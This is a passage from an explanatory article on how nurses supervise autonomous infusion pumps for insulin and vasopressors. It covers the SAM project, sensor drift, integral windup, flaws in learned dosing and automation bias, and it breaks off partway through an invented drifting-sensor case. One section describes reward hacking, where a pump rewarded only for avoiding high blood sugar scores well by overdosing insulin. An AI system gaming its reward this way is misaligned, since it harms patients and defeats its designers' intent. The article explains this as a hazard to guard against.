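# Supervising an autonomous infusion pump: how nurses can tell when it is working, when it is failing and what training they need

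## What is an autonomous infusion pump, and how does it change the nurse's job?

An infusion pump delivers a drug or fluid into a patient's body, usually into a vein, at a controlled rate. More than 70% of hospital patients receive intravenous infusions, according to *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* (Mamdani, Walker and colleagues, 2026). Ordinarily, a clinician decides the dose and a nurse enters it on the pump.

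An autonomous infusion pump sets and adjusts the dose, within set limits, based on measurements of the patient. For example, it might read a patient's blood sugar every few minutes and raise or lower the flow of insulin without a nurse's approval. The nurse's job changes from setting the rate to supervising the pump, which means watching what it does, judging whether it is right, and stepping in when it is not.

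The fullest account of what an autonomous infusion pump would mean in intensive care comes from an English research project, Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM). The project team described the pump in a detailed scenario and asked people about it, but no hospital ever deployed it.

### How a nurse runs an infusion now

The typical hospital infusion pump today is a smart pump. Its drug library lists dose limits for each drug, and the pump checks the programmed dose against them. The nurse can override the warning from a soft limit, but a hard limit blocks the dose. Staff still decide the dose. As Mamdani and colleagues point out, hospitals often set wide limits to reduce alarms, so a dose can pass the check and still be wrong for the patient.

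In *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration*, Furniss, Nelson and colleagues (2020) mapped how staff run infusions in an intensive care unit at a teaching hospital in the English Midlands. A doctor orders the drug, ideally in writing, though an emergency order may be verbal, with the paperwork done later. The nurse collects the drug, which for insulin comes ready to administer. A second nurse should check the drug, the prescription and the patient before anything starts. The first nurse then loads the syringe, programmes the pump, sets up and flushes the line, connects it and starts the infusion. After that, the nurse responds to alarms and checks the infusion every hour.

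The checking alone is a lot of work. *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022) reports that one insulin infusion involves checking about 70 pieces of information, covering the patient's identity, the nurse's identity, the prescription and the contents of the syringe. Intensive care patients typically receive 6 to 12 infusions at once. Furniss and colleagues report 10 to 20 infusions for the sickest patients, who may have two nurses instead of the usual one.

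Staff also depart from the written procedure. Furniss and colleagues found that nurses sometimes skip the double check, often do it together instead of independently, and occasionally do it after the infusion has started. One reason is that a nurse has to leave their own patient to check a colleague's infusion, so the rules about checking conflict with the rules about not leaving patients. The fair comparison for an autonomous pump is therefore this ordinary, adaptable practice, not the written procedure.

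Insulin adds a repeating calculation. Intensive care patients often need it, because severe illness can push up blood sugar even in people without diabetes, and the right dose keeps shifting. Rosen, Romig and colleagues (2021), in *Smart agent system for insulin infusion protocol management*, set out the routine at their own hospital, Johns Hopkins in Baltimore. Every hour the nurse has to:

1. look up the patient's current and previous blood sugar in the electronic record;
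2. work out how fast it is rising or falling per hour;
3. find the instruction for that level and that speed in a first table, which gives a multiplier if the dose needs to change;
4. use the multiplier and the current infusion rate to find the size of the change in a second table;
5. add the change to the current rate, or subtract it;
6. have a second nurse check the working, document it, and enter the new rate on the pump.

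The patient's record and the pump do not exchange data, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *New Automated Insulin Infusion System May Potentially Reduce Medical Errors, Improve Care* (2021). The nurse therefore transfers the numbers by hand, and can misread, miscalculate or mistype them each time.

### Closed-loop control

An autonomous pump uses closed-loop control, which means it repeatedly and automatically adjusts a dose to keep a measured value near a target. A household thermostat works the same way. It measures the room's temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. In a closed-loop insulin system, a sensor acts as the thermometer and the pump as the boiler.

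In *Fully closed-loop insulin delivery in inpatients receiving nutritional support*, Boughton, Bally and colleagues (2019) tested an autonomous insulin pump on ordinary hospital wards in Cambridge and Bern. Staff entered the patient's weight and usual daily insulin dose. A sensor under the skin then measured glucose, and every 12 minutes an algorithm on a tablet computer calculated a new infusion rate and sent it to the pump without anyone confirming the change.

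Too much insulin is far more serious than an overheated room, and nobody can remove it once it is in the body. The algorithm therefore used a mathematical model of the patient to predict where glucose was heading, rather than only reacting to the latest reading. It aimed for 5.8 to 7.2 millimoles per litre and moved that target when its predictions were less accurate. As readings came in, it updated the model to fit the patient. Fixed safety rules limited the infusion rate and stopped insulin if glucose fell to 4.2 or was dropping quickly. If the sensor signal disappeared, an alarm sounded, and after 30 minutes the pump returned to a preset rate.

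### The SAM scale and its reference patient

Not every automatic pump is autonomous. To mark the difference, the SAM team's paper *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2020) adapted the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for cars, which runs from level 0, no automation, to level 5, full automation. A purely manual pump is at level 0. Today's smart pump is at level 2 because it can carry out some checks automatically, such as identifying the drug and the patient. A level 5 pump starts with a clinical guideline and modifies it, learning from continuous monitoring of how the patient responds to the drug.

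The team then chose one imaginary patient, a 68-year-old with type 2 diabetes. The patient is in intensive care with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which began with pneumonia. The patient's blood sugar is high enough to need fast-acting insulin, given into a vein. The team chose insulin because people without clinical training understand blood sugar and because the protocol is fairly simple. The 2022 paper describes three versions of this patient's care.

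| | Manual | Automated | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks of patient, nurse, prescription and syringe | Nurse checks about 70 pieces of information by hand | Barcodes | Barcodes |
| Programming and starting | Nurse enters the programme and limits and presses start | Pump programmes itself, selects its rate limits and starts without final human confirmation | As in the automated version |
| Choice of insulin protocol | Clinical protocol | Pre-programmed protocol | System selects the best fit from the patient's records |
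| Changes of rate | Nurse reviews blood sugar results and adjusts the rate | System asks the nurse to intervene if known factors, such as steroid treatment, are likely to defeat the protocol | Pump adjusts the rate from continuous blood sugar readings, partly in advance of need |

An automated pump takes over checking and typing, the parts of the job where people are least reliable. An autonomous pump also takes over the clinical judgement about how much insulin the patient needs now. It works out an individual protocol from the patient's readings, so after a day or two its dosing may no longer match any table the nurse knows.

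The pump may adapt only within its hard and soft limits, but it also selects those limits, and nobody confirms the selection. Presumably it draws them from a drug library that pharmacists maintain, in which case people set the limits in advance for patients in general. The nurse at the bedside has not agreed to them for the particular patient.

### What the project did

SAM brought together Human Reliability Associates (a safety consultancy), NHS Digital (then the health service's technology body) and clinicians at Royal Derby Hospital. Its funding came from a programme on the safety of autonomous systems that the University of York runs with the Lloyd's Register Foundation.

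Between May and November 2019, Sujan and White's team interviewed 26 people for 20 to 45 minutes each: 4 former intensive care patients, 13 hospital staff, 5 technology developers and 4 people from regulation and standards. They asked how an autonomous pump might change patients' experience and working practices, what would assure people of its safety, and how to investigate incidents involving one. Participants in every group thought AI might reduce errors, since a machine does not get tired or distracted. The researchers were more cautious, and pointed to accident investigations in other industries where automation had not simply removed human error.

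Alongside the interviews, the team analysed the work itself. According to the 2020 paper by Sujan and colleagues, they broke the present infusion process into tasks and looked for ways a person could fail at each one. They then worked with an anaesthetist, an intensive care nurse and a pharmacist to map a future process that included the autonomous pump, and asked 10 more clinicians for their views. Furniss and colleagues contributed the study of everyday practice, which came out of roughly monthly meetings between September 2018 and May 2019 and identified 38 functions in running an infusion. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* also lists a hazard analysis that used a method from NHS Digital.

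This study is good evidence about the work a pump would become part of, and about what people expect and fear. It is much weaker evidence about how nurses would behave, because the participants were imagining a machine that none of them had used. Only 4 of the 26 had the job title of intensive care nurse, all at one hospital. The study could not measure how often a nurse would notice a pump giving the wrong dose.

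### What exists in late 2026

Hospitals do not yet have the SAM pump. Mamdani and colleagues, a panel of pharmacists and informatics specialists from the United States and Canada, wrote in March 2026 that they knew of no AI algorithm in any smart pump. Many hospitals also lack the basic infrastructure. As of 2021, only 9% to 15% of US hospitals had connected their pumps to their electronic records. But closed-loop systems for single drugs exist, and some have done well in trials.

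The insulin results are the most encouraging, but they come from patients outside intensive care who received insulin under the skin. In the trial by Boughton and colleagues, 21 patients on the closed-loop system spent 68.4% of the time in the target blood sugar range, against 36.4% for 22 patients on conventional insulin, with no severe low blood sugar in either group. A related system, CamAPS HX, raised time in range from 37.7% to 52.8% among 26 adults on dialysis, according to *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, a 2026 review. One patient in that trial had severe low blood sugar during the closed-loop period while the algorithm was not running, so the hours when a machine has stopped dosing need attention too.

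In intensive care the work on insulin has mostly reached partial steps:

- **Sensors.** Continuous glucose monitors are routine for many people with diabetes at home, but researchers had tried them on only small numbers of intensive care patients before Santamaria, Selers and Reid (2025), in *Accuracy of continuous glucose monitoring in critically ill patients*, assessed 103 in Melbourne.
- **Calculators.** Giovannetti, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Glucose Monitoring–Guided Insulin Infusion in Critically Ill Patients Promotes Safety*, fed such readings into a computer calculator for insulin infusions and reviewed its use in 35 patients.
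- **Advice.** A machine-learning model named GLUCOSE suggests insulin doses after heart surgery. Mount Sinai's *AI-Driven Model Supports Safer and More Precise Blood Sugar Management* presents it as help for doctors, who keep the decision.

The other main area is vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The argument for automating them is strong because blood pressure can change within minutes. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, a 2026 review, notes observational data in which infusions of noradrenaline, a common vasopressor, were outside their target range about half the time. The review describes adjustment by hand as the current standard of care, some fifty years after the first automated systems for controlling blood pressure.

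Researchers have tested closed-loop vasopressor systems in randomised trials, including one in 18 patients with severe brain injury, but it is still unclear whether these systems are safer than a clinician. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference between closed-loop and manual control in the total dose of noradrenaline or in adverse events. Only three trials reported major adverse events. The risk with closed-loop control was 0.73 times the risk with manual control, but the confidence interval ran from 0.15 to 3.44, so the systems could greatly reduce the risk or greatly increase it. More complex systems are further from clinical use. *Automated hemodynamic resuscitation system for computer-controlled norepinephrine, vasopressin, and fluid therapy*, published in September 2026,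 reports a test in eight dogs of a system that controls two vasopressors and fluid together.

In this field, "learning" can mean two different things. The ward system that Boughton and colleagues tested adjusts its model to each patient during treatment, which is close to what the SAM scenario describes. GLUCOSE was developed through reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm improves through trial and feedback, but its output goes to a doctor rather than directly to the patient. The first kind is harder for a nurse to supervise because the pump may behave differently on Thursday than it did on Tuesday. On the published evidence, no intensive care unit routinely gives intravenous insulin with a pump that both adapts in this way and changes doses without confirmation.

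### A partial step: the insulin "smart agent"

The closest look at nurses working with automated insulin dosing in intensive care is the simulation by Rosen and colleagues. Their "smart agent" linked the electronic record to the infusion pump. It retrieved the blood sugar values, then calculated and proposed a new rate. The nurse could accept or modify the proposal and then had to confirm the rate at the pump, so a person still authorised every dose.

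Twenty critical care nurses each worked through 12 simulated cases between May and July 2018, six with the smart agent and six with the manual protocol. An error meant that the nurse confirmed a different rate from the one the protocol required. Nurses made 20 errors in 120 cases (17%) with the manual protocol and none with the smart agent. The agent also cut the average time from 83 seconds to 54 and lowered nurses' reported workload.

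Some of the manual errors were serious. In one case the infusion was running at 4 units an hour and the protocol called for an increase of 2. The nurse subtracted instead of adding, and set the pump to 2 units instead of 6. Changes in the wrong direction and mistaken stops made up 40% of the errors, and the researchers thought these were very likely to alter a patient's blood sugar significantly.

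I would not read this as proof that the automated system is safer on a ward, and neither did Rosen and colleagues.

The simulation left out the second nurse's check, which might have caught some of the manual errors. It also left out distractions, other patients' needs, and any case with blood sugar so high or low that the nurse would have to go beyond the protocol. In *Space GlucoseControl system for blood glucose control in intensive care patients*, a European study of an earlier computer-assisted system in real units, 77% of 170 nurses thought it could help to avoid mistakes, but 91% said it increased their workload at least slightly.

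A larger gap for anyone interested in supervision is that the simulation did not include fault injection, which means deliberately making a simulated system fail in order to train or test the person supervising it. The simulation shows that nurses make fewer errors when a machine calculates correctly, but not whether they would have caught a machine's mistakes. Some of the nurses raised this concern in the debriefing. They worried that the agent might make clinicians lazy, leave them less aware of a patient's condition and trends, or cause deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task.

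### From user to supervisor

With a smart pump, the nurse is a user. Training covers how to load the pump, programme it and navigate its menus, and the ways it can fail are limited and reasonably well understood. Sujan and colleagues argued in 2020 that with a level 5 pump, the nurse still has to load the syringe but also supervises a system that makes its own decisions. The nurse has to make sense of those decisions and check them against clinical knowledge. They suggested a new role, an AI nurse specialist, for this work.

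A nurse supervising the pump needs to know its design envelope, meaning the patients, drugs, sensors and conditions for which its makers built and tested it. A patient can leave the envelope even when nothing in the pump has broken. The nurse may then override the pump, which means deciding to change or stop what it is doing. A handover happens when the pump passes control to a member of staff, and a takeover happens when a member of staff resumes manual control, whether or not the pump prompted it. The pump can only hand over a problem it has detected, so staff may need to take over without a prompt.

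One reason this job is difficult is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In the SAM team's example, the reference patient has sepsis and needs tighter control of blood sugar than usual. The pump has managed septic patients successfully before, but this time it does not detect the need. A nurse who has watched it succeed many times has good reason to trust it and may let the dose stand. The nurses who worked with Rosen and colleagues came to trust the smart agent more than the manual system by their second session with it. Their trust was reasonable because the agent had been right, but such trust can also lead to automation bias.

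Situation awareness is knowing what is happening to the patient, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The hourly insulin calculation is tedious and nurses often get it wrong, but it makes them look at the current blood sugar, the previous one and the present dose. An autonomous pump removes both the arithmetic and this regular look at the numbers.

Suppose the reference patient's infection gets worse and the body responds less to insulin. Overnight, the pump raises the dose from 2 to 6 units an hour, which keeps blood sugar level, so the patient looks stable on the glucose chart. A nurse who had tripled the dose by hand would have known that something was changing and would probably have called a doctor to find out what.

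## How can the pump go wrong?

A fault at any point in the loop from sensor to software to pump to patient can cause a wrong dose. If the sensor reading is wrong, the software will calculate the wrong dose and the pump will deliver it, even if both are working correctly.

Most of the published detail concerns pumps that control blood pressure. The main source is a 2026 review by Felippe, Dias and colleagues, *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*. It sorts failures into those of sensors, algorithms and the connections between devices. An insulin pump has the same parts, but blood sugar usually changes more slowly than blood pressure, so the same fault would probably take longer to cause harm and longer to become noticeable.

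### The sensor

Felippe and colleagues describe three threats to the readings: artefact, drift and delay. A fourth problem is losing the signal altogether.

An artefact is a reading that does not reflect the patient's real condition. Movement can cause one, and so can flushing the arterial line used to measure blood pressure. With an early closed-loop system for caesarean sections, which measured blood pressure with an ordinary arm cuff, staff had to interrupt automatic control in 7 of 60 patients because monitoring failed, mostly when the women shivered. Software can reject a single implausible value fairly easily, but an artefact that looks like a real fall in pressure is harder to detect.

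Drift is a gradual error in one direction. It is more dangerous than an artefact because blood sugar still appears to be smoothly controlled. Suppose the glucose sensor on an insulin pump drifts until it reads 2 millimoles per litre too high. The pump keeps the reading at 6.0, inside its target range, while the patient's real blood sugar is 4.0. A safety rule that stops insulin when the reading falls to 4.2, like the one in the ward system described earlier, uses the same sensor. It would therefore stop insulin only when real blood sugar had fallen to 2.2, which is dangerously low.

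Because of delays, the pump bases the dose on old information. An arm cuff typically gives a reading every one to five minutes, and blood pressure can drop between readings. An injection of the vasopressor phenylephrine then takes one to three minutes to work, and a change in a noradrenaline infusion takes three to five minutes.

Sensors can also lose the signal when it is most needed. Finger cuffs measure blood pressure continuously without a needle, but they work poorly when blood vessels in the hand tighten, and vasopressors cause this tightening. A line in an artery is the most reliable source, although an air bubble, a kink or a pressure sensor at the wrong height can still distort its readings.

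When readings stop, some software keeps using the last one. Felippe and colleagues accept this for very short gaps and call it hazardous for longer ones. A published rule for giving phenylephrine shows why:

rate = (10 − error%) × 3 mL/h, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 60

Here error% is the measured pressure minus the patient's normal (baseline) pressure, as a percentage of the baseline. It is negative when pressure is below baseline.

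| Measured pressure | Error% | Pump rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% below baseline | −10 | 60 mL/h |
| 5% below baseline | −5 | 45 mL/h |
| At baseline | 0 | 30 mL/h |
| 5% above baseline | +5 | 15 mL/h |
| 10% above baseline | +10 | 0 mL/h |

Suppose the patient's pressure falls to 10% below baseline and the reading then freezes. The pump runs at 60 mL/h, which is correct at first. The drug brings the pressure back to baseline, where the rate should be 30 mL/h, but the pump keeps giving 60. The rate is still 60 when the pressure reaches 10% above baseline, where the pump should have stopped. The software has done every calculation correctly from the frozen reading. If the reading instead freezes at 10% above baseline, the pump stays off while the patient's pressure falls.

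### The control software

Even with good readings, the pump's software can respond too strongly or too late. The same can happen when you adjust an unfamiliar shower. The water is cold, so you turn up the heat. Nothing changes, so you turn it up more, and then the water scalds you. Going past the target like this is called overshoot. Oscillation is when you then turn the tap too far the other way and keep going back and forth. The longer the delay between turning the tap and feeling the change, the more gently you have to turn it.

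The simplest type of controller only switches the drug on or off. The early caesarean system gave phenylephrine at a fixed rate whenever pressure was below baseline and stopped whenever it was above. It kept 94.6% of readings within 20% of the target, but pressure swung up and down, as it tends to with this type of control. When readings stay close to the switching point, the controller can also turn the drug on and off repeatedly, which engineers call chattering.

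The rule in the table above is a proportional controller, which means it changes the rate in proportion to the error. It swings less than an on-off switch, but timing still matters. *Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure*, a 2023 review, describes a trial in 214 women having caesareans. The computer gave phenylephrine either continuously or as small separate injections, with a cuff reading every minute. The injections controlled pressure more precisely. Felippe and colleagues think this was because each dose followed directly from a fresh reading.

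Studies in major surgery and critical care have used a more complex controller, known as PID (proportional–integral–derivative). In words, its formula is:

change in rate = a × (current shortfall) + b × (shortfall added up over time) + c × (how fast the shortfall is growing)

The shortfall is how far the pressure is below target, and a, b and c are fixed numbers that set how strongly the controller reacts. The middle term, the integral, is included so that a small but persistent shortfall eventually leads to a larger dose. It also causes a failure called integral windup.

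Suppose the pressure stays 10 mmHg too low for ten minutes while the pump is already at its maximum rate. The software keeps adding up the shortfall and reaches a total of 100. When the pressure returns to target, the current shortfall is zero but the total is still 100, so the software keeps setting the rate too high. The total returns to zero only after the pressure has been too high for a while, for example 10 mmHg above target for ten minutes. The usual protection is to stop adding to the total while the pump is at its maximum rate.

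In the SAM project's imaginary patient with sepsis, windup could develop over hours of high blood sugar with the insulin rate at its maximum. Once treatment controls the infection and the body responds to insulin again, a controller without protection against windup would keep giving too much insulin.

PID systems control blood pressure well when the readings are good. In the studies that Felippe and colleagues reviewed, these systems kept blood pressure in the target range 80% to 97% of the time. Patients had low blood pressure less than 2% of the time, compared with 12% to 26% with manual control. A supervising nurse would therefore mostly see the pump working well, possibly for many shifts before it first failed.

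### When a cleverer controller did worse

More complex software can also make control worse. A hospital team in Singapore built a system called DIVA, which gives women one of two vasopressors during a caesarean section. It gives phenylephrine if the heart rate is above 60 beats a minute and ephedrine if it is below. The dose is small when blood pressure is between 90% and 100% of baseline, and twice as large when pressure is lower.

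The team then built an advanced version, ADIVA, which also responds to the trend in blood pressure. ADIVA injects the drug in 4.5 to 13.5 seconds if pressure has been falling over the previous ten seconds, and in 30 seconds if it has been rising. *Evaluating an advanced double intravenous vasopressor automated system to treat hypotension* (Tan, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) compared the two versions in 94 women.

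| | DIVA | ADIVA |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance from baseline pressure | 9.5% | 13.1% |
| Fluctuation ("wobble") | 6.3% | 8.3% |
| Readings within 20% of baseline | 84.9% | 74.2% |
| Readings more than 20% below baseline | 5.8% | 8.8% |

About the same proportion of women in each group had at least one low reading. By subtraction, the share of readings more than 20% above baseline rose from about 9% to 17%. Much of the extra error was therefore pressure that was too high.

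Felippe and colleagues blame the trend-following logic, which they think mistook noise from the finger sensor for real changes. That is plausible, but the trial cannot prove it, because ADIVA also gave larger doses when pressure was very low and started giving the drug earlier, while pressure was still up to 10% above baseline. Tan and colleagues suspected the early doses as well as the fast injections. The trial does show that a software change that looks like an improvement can make a pump less accurate, and that the designers may not find out until they compare the versions in patients.

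### The connections, the drug line and the patient

After the software chooses a dose, the command has to reach the pump. Felippe and colleagues found two studies that reported communication failures, in which dose updates arrived late or not at all. The causes included third-party driver software and devices that used different communication protocols. If a command to reduce the dose is lost, the pump may continue at the old rate. Devices can also use different units, or their clocks can differ, so that an old reading looks new.

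These faults are more likely when a hospital combines a monitor, a controller and a pump from different manufacturers, each tested separately. A controller that is safe with one monitor and pump may be unsafe with another pair that responds more slowly. Replacing a monitor can therefore change how the pump behaves, even if the software stays the same.

The next weak point is the line into the vein. The pump can measure how far it has pushed the syringe's plunger, but not how much drug has reached the blood. If an insulin line leaks, the patient's blood sugar rises, so the pump raises the rate, and blood sugar rises further. When a nurse finds the leak and reconnects the line, the patient receives insulin too fast, at the rate the pump set while much of the drug was leaking out.

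The loop can also hide a mistake. If someone loads a syringe at twice the usual concentration, the pump will detect blood sugar falling too fast and reduce the rate, perhaps to about half. Control may then look normal. But if a nurse takes over and sets the usual rate by hand, the patient will get a double dose.

Finally, the patient's situation can change in ways the sensor does not show in time. *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems* (Avital, Snider and colleagues, 2022) lists concerns raised at a workshop held by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including how such systems handle disturbances and their inability to anticipate them. If staff stop a patient's tube feed for a scan, the nurse knows that less sugar is about to enter the blood. The pump can respond only after the reading starts to fall, while the insulin it has already given is still working.

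Testing cannot cover every such situation. Chalumuri, Arabidarrehdor and colleagues (2024), in *A Lumped-Parameter Model of the Cardiovascular System Response*, warn that small animal and clinical studies may miss conditions in which a closed-loop device is unsafe. The team, which included FDA researchers, used data from sheep to build simulated patients for testing systems that give fluids after bleeding, then checked the results against data from pigs. Simulation allows many more tests, but only of the conditions its designers thought to include.

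### Learned dosing and the "AI Clinician"

People wrote the dosing rules for the systems described so far. A learned system derives its dosing rule from data, usually through reinforcement learning, in which it receives a reward, such as points when a patient survives. Testing random doses on patients would be unethical, so researchers normally train these systems on old hospital records.

The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented it in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They divided each patient's record into four-hour blocks and assigned each block to one of 750 patient states. For each state, the system could choose among 25 combinations of the two treatments. The system earned 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and lost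 100 if the patient died. The researchers estimated that its best policy would have done better than the doctors.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, argued that this result was unreliable. In the original results, a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the system. In one patient, blood pressure was below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour period while this version advised no treatment.

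They put this down to three design choices:

- **The scoring method.** It gave most weight to past cases in which the doctors had happened to do what the policy recommended. A policy could avoid a bad score by differing from the doctors in the hardest cases.
- **The reward.** It counted only survival, so the system had no direct reason to learn that vasopressors correct low blood pressure.
- **The four-hour blocks.** Pressure can collapse, a doctor can treat it, and it can recover, all within one block. The record then shows a normal average pressure and a vasopressor, which could teach the system to give vasopressors to patients who do not need them.

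Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that Jeter's team had tested a different model on a small part of the data, 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. They said that one patient's chart proved nothing, and that this patient was unusual because the real doctors had also tolerated very low pressure for more than ten hours. They argued that the no-drug policy scored well because the method judged it only on patients who had received no drugs, and these were the healthiest. In their view, this bias did not affect the AI Clinician, because it gave more vasopressor on average than the doctors did. They defended the survival reward because treatments that improve blood pressure or urine output in the short term have sometimes worsened survival. They accepted that the four-hour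 interval was "quite coarse".

The reply largely answers the example of the single patient, but the score is still not a safe basis for dosing, because a method that can rank "no drugs" above normal care needs checking against real outcomes. Komorowski's team themselves wrote that the system was nowhere near ready for closed-loop use.

### Training records that reverse cause and effect

Later evidence supports the criticism of the four-hour blocks. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) examined the records of intensive care patients on insulin infusions. Suppose a nurse sees high blood sugar at 10:40 and raises the insulin at 10:45. If researchers group the data by the hour and match each dose to the previous hour's readings, the high reading appears to come after the extra insulin. The software could learn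 that insulin raises blood sugar. This reversal affected more than 70% of the cases in which a reading and the response to it fell within the same block.

The team then trained dosing systems on data from 30 simulated patients with type 1 diabetes and tested them on the simulator. Systems trained on four-hour blocks performed up to 60% worse than those trained on the original timings, and worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions they had learned from. The standard check on past data did not reveal the problem, because it predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the baseline for systems that only matched it or did worse.

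The size of the effect may differ in a hospital, because simulated patients are simpler than real ones and the simulation timed decisions at random, whereas a nurse acts faster when a patient gets worse. But 43 of the 50 medical studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed had regrouped their data in a similar way, and only three had tested their system prospectively in people. The fault can be avoided, since two of the three learning methods clearly beat the simulated clinician when the team kept the original timings.

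### Patients unlike the training data

A learned system may perform well on patients like those in its training records and badly on others. Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, compared the hourly doses of the insulin model GLUCOSE with those that two senior endocrinologists chose with hindsight. On patients from the hospital where it had trained, the model's average error was 0.9 units, against 1.97 for the treating doctors. On patients from other hospitals, its error was 1.90 units, against 2.24 for the doctors, so it was still closer but had lost most of its advantage. Each comparison used only ten patients.

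The model covers only the first 24 hours after surgery. It has no information about food, which matters little then because patients eat almost nothing. A patient with sepsis on the fifth day of tube feeding would be well outside the conditions it was designed for. Desman and colleagues suggest training the model further before using it for sepsis.

The data can differ from the training data even if the disease is the same. *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care* (Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) tested the AI Clinician, which had learned from intensive care records, on patients in emergency departments. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review, reports that fewer than 1% of patients had complete data by the sixth hour, a figure that appears to come from this study. A system that needs a full set of blood results has to estimate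 any that are missing, and the dose then depends partly on those estimates.

Records also leave out some of the reasons for treatment. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used data from 14,453 patients to develop a model that recommends when to add vasopressin as a second vasopressor. Lesnick, in a summary for the website JournalFeed, reports that the model would have recommended it for 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. Patients whose treatment matched the model's advice had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital.

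Patients in the study whose treatment matched the reinforcement learning rule may have survived more often because earlier vasopressin saves lives, or because they were less ill in ways the records did not capture. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) cites evidence that how sick patients were when they started the drug mattered more than the exact timing. A specialist quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* cautioned that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. An autonomous pump that learned such a rule would apply it to every patient, including the many whose doctors had a good reason to hold off on the drug.

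### A badly chosen reward

A learned system learns to increase the reward its designers gave it, which may differ from what they wanted. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, a 2025 review, warns of "reward hacking", in which a badly designed reward lets software earn points in ways that make no physical sense. For example, an insulin pump that earned points only for avoiding high blood sugar could score well by giving too much insulin.

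Good rewards are hard to write for medicine because the outcomes that matter are rare, come late and are difficult to specify (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026). Patients care about survival after 90 days, but it is weak evidence of whether the dose at 3 a.m. was right. Blood pressure shows a dose's effect within minutes, but it can look good while the patient is getting worse.

Some designers combine a reward with a separate limit. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) describes a sepsis system that earns reward for improving a score of organ function and loses some for using vasopressors. The system must also keep blood lactate, a sign that tissues lack oxygen, below 8.5 millimoles per litre, because the reward does not fully capture that danger. A separate limit is sensible, but this one is loose. The definition of septic shock includes lactate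 above 2, so a patient could become very ill before lactate reaches 8.5.

### Changed behaviour after an update

An update can change how a pump doses even if its screen and controls look the same. The evidence is indirect, since hospitals do not yet run learned pumps that could be updated. ADIVA shows that a new version can be worse than the old one. GLUCOSE shows that retraining can give varying results. To allow for chance differences between training runs, Desman and colleagues trained 200 models and kept the one with the best results on their test patients. If a manufacturer retrained such a system on newer records, the new version might treat most patients better and a few worse.

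Leaving the software unchanged also carries a risk. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, notes that changes in medical practice can make a sepsis model less accurate over time. For example, if a unit adopts a new feeding routine, a pump that learned from patients on the old routine may no longer suit the unit's patients.

### Which failures can the pump detect in itself?

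A pump can detect a failure only if the failure affects the data it receives. With a second, independent measurement, it can detect some failures that it could not detect from the first alone.

| Can the pump detect it? | Failures | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, with suitable checks | Lost signal; impossible values or sudden jumps; a command the pump does not acknowledge; a long spell at the maximum rate; repeated swings in dose | The fault shows in the pump's own readings, commands or timing |
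| Only with a second measurement | Sensor drift; a pressure sensor at the wrong height; an old reading that arrives labelled as new | The values look plausible until a blood sample or a separate cuff disagrees |
| Usually not | A leak too small to trigger an alarm; the wrong concentration in a correctly labelled syringe; a feed that is about to stop; an illness or treatment missing from its data; a badly chosen reward; worse dosing after an update | The pump has no information that would show the problem |

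The first row applies only if the manufacturer has built the checks. A frozen signal is easy to detect, but a pump that holds the last reading without checking how old it is will not detect one. Software can also compare a patient's age, diagnosis and test results with its training data. This would identify some patients outside the design envelope, but not those who differ in something nobody recorded.

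A symptom is also easier to detect than its cause. A pump may be stuck at its maximum insulin rate because the line is leaking, the sensor is drifting or the patient's infection is getting worse, and each needs a different response from the nurse. Felippe and colleagues found that studies report how well these systems control blood pressure much more fully than how often they fail, so nobody can yet say how common each failure is.

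## What can a nurse check to tell right from wrong behaviour?

A nurse has to find the faults that the pump cannot detect in itself. A good blood sugar reading on the screen does not rule out a sensor fault, because the pump holds that number on target even when the sensor is wrong.

Apart from small random variation, the reading is a simple sum:

displayed value = true value + sensor error

When the displayed value is on target, the true value is the target minus the sensor's error. The same thing happens in other closed-loop systems. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026), an engineering paper about a machine that makes hydrogen, notes that if the controller ignores a sensor fault, the measured current settles at the target while the real current stays off it.

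### A constructed case: the drifting sensor

This case is invented, including the insulin rates and how fast the sensor drifts. The SAM project's reference patient, who has sepsis, is on an autonomous insulin pump with a blood glucose target of 8 mmol/L (millimoles per litre) and a steady tube feed. The sensor is accurate at first, but then starts to read too high, and the error grows by 0.5 mmol/L every hour.

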